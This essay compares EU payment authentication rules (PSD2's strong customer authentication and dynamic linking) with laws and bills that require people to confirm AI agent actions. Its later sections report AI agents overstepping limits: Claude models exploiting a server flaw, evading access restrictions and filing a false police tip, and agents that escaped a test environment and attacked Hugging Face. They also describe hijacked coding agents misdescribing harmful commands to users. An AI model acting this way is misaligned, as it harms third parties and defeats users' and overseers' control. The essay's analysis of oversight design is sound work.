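# Lessons from Europe's payment authentication rules for laws requiring human confirmation of AI actions

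## How Europe's payment authentication rule works

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a European Union rule that requires people paying electronically to prove their identity with two independent factors, drawn from something they know, something they hold and something they are. Most Europeans know it as the step in an online purchase where they enter a fingerprint or a PIN in their bank's app. The rule is part of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), and has applied since September 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), usually called the technical standards, sets out how SCA works and when a payment company may skip it.

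Some laws and bills would now require something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, sending or deleting, rather than only producing text. A person confirms an agent's action by approving that one action before it takes effect. For example, an agent might prepare an order for a train ticket but not place it until a person has looked at it and agreed.

The payment rule is a good source of evidence on how such a duty works in practice, because banks must follow it and it affects billions of payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), counts about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Roughly four in ten went through SCA. The report uses fraud statistics that PSD2 requires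 payment companies to send to their national authorities at least once a year. The data cover all the countries only from the first half of 2022, more than two years after the rule began, so they are much better for comparing payments with and without SCA than for comparing the years before and after the rule.

A person normally starts a payment and then proves who they are, but an AI agent takes the action itself, often for someone who has already logged in. The open question is then whether that person wants the action.

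### The parties to a payment

A card payment involves at least four parties. The payer holds the card, and the payee, usually a merchant, receives the money. The issuer is the company, normally a bank, that gave the payer the card. The acquirer is the company that contracts with the merchant to accept and process card payments. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer.

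The merchant controls the checkout page and wants the sale to go through, but the issuer knows the customer, holds the phone number or app registration, and can check a fingerprint or a code. An online card payment therefore needs a way for the merchant to hand the customer over to the issuer during the purchase and get the customer back afterwards.

A credit transfer is simpler because the payer directly instructs the bank that holds their account to send money to the payee's account. That bank runs both the screen where the payer types the order and the check that follows.

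PSD2 also covers payment initiation service providers, which place payment orders for payers. Their software connects a merchant's website to the payer's online bank. The bank must let the provider rely on the bank's own authentication procedure, and the payer still has to authenticate. This is probably the closest thing in PSD2 to software that acts at a person's request, although the request is for one particular payment.

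### What Article 97 requires, and when

Article 97 of the European Union's directive puts the duty on the payment service provider (a bank or other payment company), not on the customer. The provider must apply SCA on three occasions:

- when the payer accesses a payment account online;
- when the payer initiates an electronic payment;
- when the payer does anything else online or at a distance that could expose the account to fraud or other misuse.

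A login or an electronic payment is easy to recognise, but the last item requires someone to judge whether an action is risky. It can cover actions that move no money but make later theft easier. For instance, the technical standards require SCA when a customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees, because a thief on that list could receive later payments without a fresh check. A law that required confirmation of "high-risk" AI actions without listing them would depend entirely on this kind of judgment.

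For remote payments (those made over the internet or another distance channel), Article 97 also requires dynamic linking, which ties each authentication to one amount and one payee.

Article 97 requires SCA when the payer does something. If a merchant takes a payment under an earlier agreement, without the customer taking part at that moment, SCA is not required, although the customer must authenticate when first giving permission. The duty also excludes orders by post or telephone and payments with anonymous instruments. SCA is not compulsory where only one of the two payment companies is in the EEA, which matters for purchases from foreign shops. The rule covers companies that pay electronically as well as consumers.

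The legislators told the EBA to base exemptions within that scope on the level of risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, and the channel. Exemptions are optional, so a provider can always ask for SCA anyway.

PSD2 is still in force, but its replacement is close. DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026), a law firm's note, dates the provisional deal on the new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) to 27 November 2025 and lists SCA among the duties that continue under it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December 2026, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

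### The three kinds of factor

PSD2 accepts three categories of evidence of identity. Knowledge is something only the user knows, such as a password or PIN. Possession is something only the user has, such as a phone or card reader. Inherence is something the user is, which in practice means a biometric trait such as a fingerprint or face. SCA requires at least two elements from different categories.

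The EBA applies these categories strictly. Allen (2019), in *3DS, PSD2 and strong customer authentication*, a guide for the fraud-prevention company Ravelin, reviewed the EBA's rulings on common methods. A memorised swiping pattern counts as knowledge, even though the user draws it with a finger. A one-time code sent by text message shows possession of the phone. Adding a card security code that changes regularly does not supply the required second type of evidence, because that code also shows possession. The number and security code printed on an ordinary card do not count as possession. This last ruling is especially important because for years many online shops asked only for those printed details.

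The factors must also be independent, so that, in the definition's words, "the breach of one does not compromise the reliability of the others". A second check adds protection only if a thief has to defeat it separately. If a bank asked for a password and a PIN, both things the customer knows, a single fake login page could collect them together, and the second check would add almost nothing. With a password and a code from the customer's own phone, the thief would also have to get hold of the phone or trick the customer into reading out the code.

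Smartphones complicate this idea because a customer may shop, receive the code and give the fingerprint on the same phone. One compromised device could then expose everything. The European Commission allowed the practice, but Article 9 of the technical standards requires providers to limit the damage by running the sensitive software in a separate secure environment on the phone and by having ways to detect whether someone has altered the device or the app.

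A successful check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. Nobody should be able to forge the code, work out the password from it, or use one code to predict the next. When a remote attempt fails, the provider must not reveal which factor was wrong, because that would let a thief defeat the factors one at a time. The provider must block the action, at least temporarily, after at most five failures in a row.

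### One online card purchase, step by step

None of these texts prescribes a technology. For online card payments the usual vehicle is 3-D Secure, a messaging protocol that Visa introduced in 2001 and that EMVCo, a consortium of card networks, redesigned in 2016. EMVCo's *EMV® 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022) gives the outline, and Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, traced the messages one by one. A purchase runs roughly like this:

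1. The customer types the card details into the merchant's checkout page and presses "Pay".
2. The merchant's server gives the purchase an identifier and connects the customer's browser to the issuer. The issuer sends a small script to the browser, which collects details such as the browser version, operating system, installed languages, screen size and plugins.
3. The merchant's server sends the issuer an authentication request with the card data, the merchant's account information and the details of the purchase.
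4. The issuer combines the two sets of data and assesses the risk of fraud.
5. The issuer answers. It may report a successful authentication straight away, in which case the customer notices nothing; the industry calls this the frictionless route. Or it may report that a challenge is necessary.
6. For a challenge, the issuer opens its own window inside the checkout and asks the customer to authenticate, for example with a one-time code sent to the registered phone or with a biometric check.
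7. The issuer verifies the response and sends the merchant the result, together with a cryptographic hash that later allows the network to check that nobody has tampered with the messages.
8. Authorisation follows. The request for the money itself goes to the issuer, which approves or declines it in the usual way.

Authentication and authorisation are separate decisions. A customer can pass the challenge and still have the payment declined, for lack of funds, say.

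Customers mostly can't see how an issuer chooses between the silent route and a challenge. Ali and colleagues tried to infer this by making 64 purchases at two British retailers with four cards. They varied the price ($13 or $406) and the country they bought from (the United Kingdom, where the cards came from, or Germany), and in some purchases they fed the issuer false data about the computer. Changing any one of these made a challenge five to seven times as likely. Yet when they bought from Germany and also changed the price or the computer data, the chance of a challenge reached only 60%. The issuers preferred to decline these purchases, which were almost certain to fail.

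The sample is small, and the purchases date from 2018 or earlier, before SCA was compulsory, so the percentages are no guide to current practice. The experiment is more useful for showing what issuers did when they could choose whether to ask the customer to authenticate. They asked fairly rarely, and relied on background data to approve or refuse payments.

SCA limited that freedom. As Allen pointed out, background data about the browser and the purchase does not count as one of the factors, however much of it the issuer has. So for a payment within the rule's scope, an issuer may now use the silent route only under an exemption. The merchant's acquirer can request an exemption, but the issuer makes the final decision. EMVCo also lets the issuer choose the challenge method, so customers of different banks see quite different screens for the same purchase.

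A credit transfer is much simpler. The customer logs in to the bank, which already calls for strong customer authentication (SCA), enters the payee and the amount, and authenticates the payment on the bank's own screen or app. The bank then sends the money.

### The problem behind the rule

The legislators wanted to stop thieves who obtain a customer's card details or passwords and use them to impersonate the customer. Card details are easy to misuse this way because they stay the same for years and customers give them to every online shop they buy from. Ali and colleagues called a system built on card details "inherently insecure" and cited breaches at Ticketmaster and British Airways, where attackers got the details from the merchant's side and customers could not have prevented the theft.

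Fraud in payments made without the physical card grew by 66% between 2011 and 2016 and came to make up 73% of card fraud, according to ECB figures cited by Allen. On British cards, such fraud had reached £432.3 million by 2016, about 70% of all card fraud in the United Kingdom. The recitals of PSD2, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the directive, mention growing security risks and phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into giving up their credentials. The technical standards likewise refer to credentials that were "lost, stolen, or misappropriated".

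The logic of SCA is sound against a thief who has only a copied card number, because the issuer can also require a code from a phone the thief does not have. Theft of card details still accounted for about 56% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, who suggest that fraudsters look for purchases where SCA need not apply, such as those outside the EEA. SCA's logic also depends on the thief and the customer being different people with different phones, so it offers much less protection when the customer makes the payment personally because someone has lied to them.

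### How many payments it reaches

SCA covers most of the money and, for cards, a minority of the payments. The EBA and ECB give these shares of electronic payments for 2024, with e-money meaning prepaid electronic balances:

| Type of payment | With SCA, by value | With SCA, by number |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | 77% | about 71% |
| Card payments | 64% | 40% |
| E-money payments | about 70% | 38% |

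The gap between the two card figures comes mostly from shops, where people now normally pay small amounts by tapping a card or phone, often without a PIN under the contactless exemption. The average card payment in 2024 was about €36, while the average credit transfer was €5,370. A check that skips small payments covers a larger share of the total value than of the number of payments.

The other 60% of card payments include lawful exemptions and payments outside the rule, so the figure doesn't measure non-compliance. It also combines payments in shops with online payments, where much more of the fraud occurs. Remote purchases made up only about 18% of card payments by number in 2024 but about 83% of the value of card fraud.

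Choosing a measure would be harder for AI agents. A regulator can quickly see from the amounts whether unconfirmed payments are small, but deleted files and sent emails have no common unit. A regulator could learn little from a count of confirmed actions about how much harm the unconfirmed ones could do.

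## Laws and bills that would require a person to confirm AI actions

Very few laws require a person to approve what an AI system is about to do. Lawmakers more often write about "human oversight" or a "human in the loop", and those phrases cover at least four duties. A person may have to approve an action before it takes effect, review a decision that software has proposed or already made, be able to stop a system while it runs, or give an agent a mandate and keep the power to withdraw it. Of these, approval beforehand most resembles SCA.

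Another difference is that SCA applies when a payer does a particular thing, such as making a payment, while most AI laws apply to software used for a particular purpose, such as hiring or policing. An agent that mistakenly deletes a person's files or emails their colleagues may fall outside all of these laws, however much harm it does.

### Approval before an action

The strictest example is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2024. The article covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check in a banking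 app.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and such software is most useful in those fields. The Act's recitals add that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. Such a log would record that two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they compared the faces.

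Here people confirm the software's conclusion, and an official then acts on it. Singapore's guidance comes closer to having people confirm an agent's own actions. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises companies to set checkpoints where an agent must wait for human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The framework is voluntary, and each company chooses its own checkpoints.

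One binding rule of this kind, from payments law, probably already applies to shopping agents in Europe. If an agent prepares a card payment for its user, the user normally still has to complete strong customer authentication (SCA).

### Review of a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A human therefore often reviews the decision only after it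 is made and if somebody complains.

The GDPR also differs from SCA in whom the human check protects. A bank customer who authenticates a payment is guarding their own money, whereas under Article 22 a lender's employee reviews a decision that affects the applicant. Approving an AI agent's actions can be like either case. Users protect themselves when they approve a purchase, but when they approve an email or a public complaint, they are also deciding for its recipients, whom they may not care much about.

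American states have passed or proposed many review duties, mostly one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveyed them and found little agreement on the verb. Some bills require "oversight" and others "significant oversight"; some require "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". Others prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, or make a human the "final" decision-maker. These examples from Khan's survey run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

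| Words or duty | Where | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| "Human involvement" | Virginia HB 1642, a 2025 law | Takes some part in critical criminal justice decisions |
| Review by a physician | Washington, a 2026 law | Reviews any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit |
| "Unimpeded authority" to override | California SB 1011, a 2026 bill | Can overrule an AI model in critical infrastructure |
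| Independent corroboration | California SB 947, a 2026 bill | Gathers separate evidence about a worker before an employer acts on an algorithm's recommendation |
| Ban on using the software | Texas SB 815, a 2025 law | Makes any decision to deny a healthcare benefit without an algorithm |

A law's choice of verb affects how much checking it requires. A clerk can "review" a file by opening it for a few seconds, but cannot compile separate evidence that quickly. Washington's rule is close to prior approval, since the physician has to look before the insurer refuses the benefit. A 2025 Kentucky law makes review depend on the level of risk or the type of use. Under some other bills, a business need not disclose that AI helped write a document if a person has reviewed it, and Khan warns that even a cursory look can then become "an escape clause".

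The survey dates from 5 August 2026, before California's legislature ended its session, so the two California bills may have since become law or failed.

### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act also contains a general duty that is broader and looser than the two-person check. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The duty doesn't require a person to approve each action. A company could comply by having a trained employee watch a system that acts by itself, as long as the employee can actually intervene.

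Neither duty applies yet, so Europe has no experience of how they work. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For high-risk AI inside products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The two-person check is due to start on the earlier date.

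The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after a serious incident, and a company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

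The bill defines a serious incident to include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, as well as a system interfering with its own shutdown. It would do little about a single wrong purchase or deleted folder, because the action would be complete before anyone tried to shut the system down. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. On 6 August, its sponsor, Ted Lieu, was still calling for it to pass that year (Representative Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

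### A mandate that the user can withdraw

Senator Mark Warner's bill addresses the opposite concern, that large websites might shut out agents their customers want to use. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner released as a discussion draft in June, would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers the right to appoint an agent. The agent could handle shopping, posts, account settings and other dealings with the platform. The user would have to authorise the agent expressly, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

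The draft does not require a person to approve individual actions. A user grants the mandate once, and after that the agent must act with ordinary care, follow the user's "directions or reasonable expectations", and keep real-time records that the user can inspect. It may not pass its authority to another agent without specific permission. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would register the companies that provide agents and could set the scope of their access in particular commercial settings. The agency might use that power to require confirmation of large transfers, for example, but the draft does not oblige it to do so.

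One clause would prevent users from waiving the agent's duties "by any form of user consent", so a company could not escape those duties by getting the user to press "approve" first.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. In its summary of that version, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also describes delegation, registration and duties of care, but no approval of individual actions. The firm notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. This bill and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

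### The case for confirmation

Supporters of human control argue that agents can now do things that nobody can undo. Lieu made this case for the AI Kill Switch Act, saying "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as CFO Dive reported. He gave financial transactions and transport systems as examples. A user can ignore a bad answer but cannot recall an email, and may not be able to recover a payment, so checking beforehand is more useful in such cases than a right to complain later.

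They also want someone to be answerable. Senator Warner's office (2026) demanded that agents be "accountable to the people they serve". A confirmation creates a record of who agreed to which action, which is useful when an agent has sent something under a user's name and the people involved all blame the software.

The third argument is that agents sometimes do things that neither the user nor the developer intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of case from its tests and internal work. The company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites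 belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

The best-known case happened on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form, claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, left the contact fields empty and submitted it. The page did not describe a suspect. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found that the tip had been marked as spam and had not been forwarded to investigators.

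A person who had to approve that form would very likely have stopped it, since the tip was plainly invented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September and told the police in October. The delay strengthens the argument for requiring approval beforehand, because relying on a later review of records left a false statement in a police system for more than two months.

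But a confirmation rule could easily miss a case like this. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A law that required confirmation for a similar list of actions would have had the same gap. A law with a general term such as "high-risk action" might have covered the tip, but only if the company had considered web forms risky beforehand.

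Fortune also describes a case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning the model works around obstacles when it cannot finish a task. A persistent model may not stop if it is left to decide when to ask, so the software that sends the form or payment would have to hold it until a person agrees. Card payments already work like this, because the card issuer, rather than the merchant, runs the challenge.

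Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations and building tools that blocked all the described cases in the company's tests. It did not require a person to confirm every action. The incidents are good evidence that agents need some barrier before they act on real websites, but weaker evidence that the barrier should be a person.

### The objections

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, who expects opposition to the act because building shutdown functions is "costly and burdensome". With a confirmation rule, though, people's time would probably be a larger burden than engineering. If an agent takes 200 actions in a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, approval takes over half an hour. With ten agents it takes most of a working day, and the user might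 as well have done some of the tasks themselves.

Token approval is a more serious problem, because it could leave a law with all of its burdens and few of its benefits. Khan quotes researchers who dismiss the human in the loop as "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction". Workers may lack the training to judge a recommendation, or fear falling behind if they question it. They may then take the blame for a machine's mistake, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". To address this, an earlier version of California's SB 1011 would have barred companies from using performance targets that push workers to accept the model's advice. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities likewise refuse to count a "token gesture" as human involvement under the GDPR and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Both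 approaches are sensible, but a regulator would struggle to tell from a log whether a company had followed them.

Delay matters most when an agent is used for its speed. An agent defending a computer network against an attack may have only seconds to act, and waiting for a manager's approval could do more harm than a wrong action. The AI Act itself states that its two-person check should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays".

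Requiring confirmation may also fail to prevent the most dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Agents that have escaped their controls will not ask a user to approve their actions. Stopping them takes containment or an off switch that works. A confirmation law is better suited to ordinary errors by agents that remain under control.

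### Three model proposals

The existing laws and bills are too varied, and mostly too new, to test one by one against the evidence from payments. Three simpler proposals cover the main choices a legislator has. Suppose an AI agent arranging a work trip buys an €80 train ticket, books a €400 hotel room, emails a client about the dates and cancels an older, non-refundable hotel booking.

1. **Approve every high-risk action.** The law lists kinds of action, for instance payments, messages to other people, deletions and cancellations, and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. There are no exemptions. The user in the example gives four approvals. The AI Act's two-person check and Singapore's checkpoints are the nearest existing models, although the former has exceptions and the latter is voluntary.

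2. **Approve above a threshold, with exemptions.** A person approves only actions above a set level of risk, and the law lists the cases in which a provider may skip the step. This is how SCA works. With a limit of €100, the user approves the hotel room but not the train ticket. The legislator would need some other test for the email, which has no price, and for the cancellation, which nobody can reverse.

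3. **Grant a limited mandate once.** The user proves who they are and sets the limits at the start, perhaps this trip only, €600 in total and one week. The agent then takes all four actions without asking, keeps a record, and loses its authority when the user withdraws it or the week ends. Warner's bill is the closest model. The closest equivalent in payments is the merchant-initiated transaction, which a merchant takes under an earlier agreement. Much depends on how specific the mandate has to be. Permission to "manage my travel" would cover the cancellation, whether or not the user had ever thought about it.

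## What a confirmation proves, and what it is tied to

A person's approval on a screen might establish any of three things:

- identity, meaning that the right person is present;
- intent, meaning that this person wants this particular action;
- soundness, meaning that the action is correct and will not cause harm the person failed to foresee.

Suppose an accounts clerk uses a fingerprint on a phone to approve a €9,000 payment to a supplier. The fingerprint shows that the clerk is holding the phone. If the screen displayed the amount and the account, the approval is also decent evidence that the clerk meant to send that sum to that account. It is not evidence that the company owes the money or that the account belongs to the supplier.

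The legislators designed SCA to establish the payer's identity. It also establishes part of the payer's intent, through dynamic linking. It does not establish whether the payment is sound, so a customer can correctly authenticate a payment for goods that do not exist.

Many AI rules require human confirmation mainly to ensure that decisions are sound. The two people who check a face match under the AI Act are supposed to determine whether it is correct, and the physician in Washington's law has to judge whether a refusal of care is justified. A record of their approval cannot show that they did so. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent in systems of AI agents, notes that a timestamped acceptance proves that a party agreed to the terms, but not that they understood them.

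SCA's identity checks could still be useful with agents, even where nobody is worried about a thief, because they could help to show that a human gave the approval. An agent that controls a browser can press "approve" by itself, and one that reads its user's messages could enter a code sent by text. Either agent would find it much harder to supply a fingerprint on the user's phone.

### Dynamic linking, step by step

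The duty to tie a remote payment to its amount and payee comes from Article 97(2) of PSD2, in the chapter *Operational and security risks and authentication*. Article 5 of the technical standards, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, turns it into detailed steps. If a customer transfers €200 to a bicycle shop, the steps are these:

1. The customer enters the amount and the shop's account number, and the order reaches the bank.
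2. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee. It must protect both this display and the underlying data against tampering.
3. The customer authenticates with two factors, which produces a code specific to €200 and that shop.
4. Before accepting the code, the bank checks that it corresponds to the amount and payee the customer originally agreed to.
5. If anyone has changed either of them, the code is invalid.

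A bank can build the link by calculating the code from the payment itself:

code = F(k, amount, payee, n)

Here k is a secret key, n is a number used only once, and F is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. If a thief changes €200 to €2,000, the code the bank calculates will not match the one it receives. With a six-digit code, the chance of an accidental match is about one in a million.

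The rules do not require this method. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) allow one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs. The EBA has confirmed that the customer's device does not have to compute the code. According to the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a bank may leave the account number out of the code if it still meets all the requirements of Article 5. For example, it could generate a random code and store it with the amount and payee in its own records.

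Dynamic linking is a strong defence against alteration. Malicious software on the customer's computer cannot redirect an approved payment, and a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it for a different payment. But dynamic linking offers no protection if the payee was false from the start. If a customer copies the account number from a fraudster's convincing invoice, the bank displays the fraudster's account, the customer approves it, and the code matches the payment. The fraudster receives the money even though the process complied with Article 5.

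How the bank identifies the payee also affects how much the customer learns. The EBA's answer does not specify how to do this, but gives the IBAN, the international account number, as one possibility. Few people can tell from an IBAN whose account they are about to pay.

The rule is looser for batches, such as a company's monthly payments to suppliers. One authentication can cover the whole batch. The code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees, but Article 5 does not mention each payee's share. Someone who put a question to the EBA pointed out that a batch file might contain thousands of IBANs. In the EBA's view, payers should be able to check the list if they wish, so a person may approve thousands of payments after reading only the total. Approving an AI agent's plan with many steps would be quite similar.

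### What an AI action would have to be tied to

A legislator could reuse Article 5 almost unchanged for an agent's request to pay €200 to a named shop. The software would show the user the amount and the shop, tie the approval to both, and block the payment if either changed. This works because the amount and the shop describe nearly everything the payment does, and a user can understand them without knowing much else.

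Even these fields can be hard to read. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) compares two approval screens for the same order in MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. The screen showed the merchant's address when the payment went directly to the merchant, but when the payment went through an intermediary, which the paper calls a lock, the screen showed the lock's address instead. Both screens gave the amount in the token's base units, which are unfamiliar to most shoppers.

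Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department receives an email from a supplier and wants to change the supplier's bank details. The software can tie an approval to the supplier's name, the old account number and the new one. If someone alters the new number after the approval, the change fails. But none of these three fields shows the important fact, which is whether the supplier actually sent the email. The danger lies in the later payments, as it does when a bank customer's list of trusted payees is changed. To establish that the change is sound, somebody would have to call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

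A database migration, which changes how a company's database is organised, is harder still. An agent might write a script that moves customer addresses to a new table and deletes the old one. The software can tie the approval to the exact text of the script, so that changing a single character voids it. This is even stricter than dynamic linking. But the effect depends on things a manager could read every line of the script without learning: whether the new table holds everything the old one did, whether the billing program still reads the old one, and whether a recent backup exists. Running the script on a copy of the database would be better evidence of the effect than the manager's approval.

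Harm can also build up over several actions. An agent might first ask to copy a customer list into a project folder, and a day later ask to share the folder with an outside contractor. Each request looks ordinary, but together they give the contractor the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this, and that a full log reveals it only to reviewers willing to piece the events together. It proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and organises the evidence around what the pending action would result in. Here, the request to share the folder would mention the customer list. SCA offers no model for this, because Article 5 ties each code to one payment or one batch.

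### When the agent writes the summary

A payment order already contains the amount and payee, so the bank can copy them onto the screen. But most people cannot read a migration script, so someone or something has to explain it in plain words, often the same agent that would run it.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) examines coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. Many ask the user before running a sensitive command, but the user sees the agent's own description of it. An attacker who has taken control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document it reads, can make it describe a harmful command as harmless.

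In normal use, agents' descriptions of their actions seem to be mostly accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their proposed code changes with the edits themselves and found consistently high similarity in meaning. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) focuses more on the exceptions, because AI systems sometimes produce false statements and human reviewers rely on the descriptions to learn what a change is for. High average accuracy is not very reassuring, because a confirmation is most valuable in the rare case where the agent is mistaken or under attack, which is also when its summary is least reliable.

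Weng's answer is a property called "Consent Integrity", which adapts an old principle of digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". It has four conditions:

- Software outside the agent writes the description, and derives it from the real action.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the computer or a deletion that nobody can reverse.
- The user sees the description and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot alter or use.
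- No other action can run under that approval.

Article 5 already requires something close to this from banks, which must protect the display and void the code after a change. The second condition is the difficult one for agents because a program can rarely work out everything that an arbitrary command will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version, in which the software must label any action it cannot explain "uninspectable".

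Weng built part of such a system and tested it on two public collections of commands. It let through, without a warning, 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 commands from normal use as uninspectable, which would mean asking the user about nearly all of them. Trusting more programs would reduce the questions but let more misuse through. The prototype leaves out the protected channel and the part that would force every action through the check, so a finished product might do better or worse. Still, the results suggest that it is much harder to describe each action accurately for computer commands than for payments.

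*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the source of an action's description affects whether language models approve it. An agent's own justifications made the models more likely to approve. A summary drawn from the action's effect largely removed this influence, even when the agent's text was still shown. People may react differently, and Weng did not test them either. Weng promises only that the user will see a faithful description, not that they will understand it.

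A law on human confirmation could reasonably require that the agent not be the only source of the description. This would take little work for payments, because the order already contains the facts. For other actions, users would get many warnings that the software can't explain what it is about to do.

### How agent payment schemes record approval

Companies that build payment systems for agents have gone further than SCA in recording what a user approved. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

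AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of authority. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the payment companies. When the user is present, the merchant first signs the proposed order. The agent then prepares both mandates and passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary, predictable software, not a language model. The user checks the order there and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The Trusted Surface then signs both mandates.

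Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order, a digital fingerprint that changes if the order does. This extends dynamic linking beyond the amount and payee to the goods as well. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the order lists one pair of women's gold trainers in size 9 for $199, with standard shipping and 30 days for returns. If the merchant later substituted another shoe, the order would no longer match the mandate.

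The user can also sign an "open" mandate, which lets the agent buy while the user is away. In the same example, the mandate allows one pair of these trainers, from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the order against these limits. The user approves a description of acceptable purchases but never sees the actual one, much as with other kinds of standing permission.

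Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, is similar. The signed approval lasts about 15 minutes if the user confirms the final purchase, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the user sets limits and lets the agent choose. Software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size only "provide informational context". In *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out that the limits describe the transaction but not its circumstances, such as whether the venue is open.

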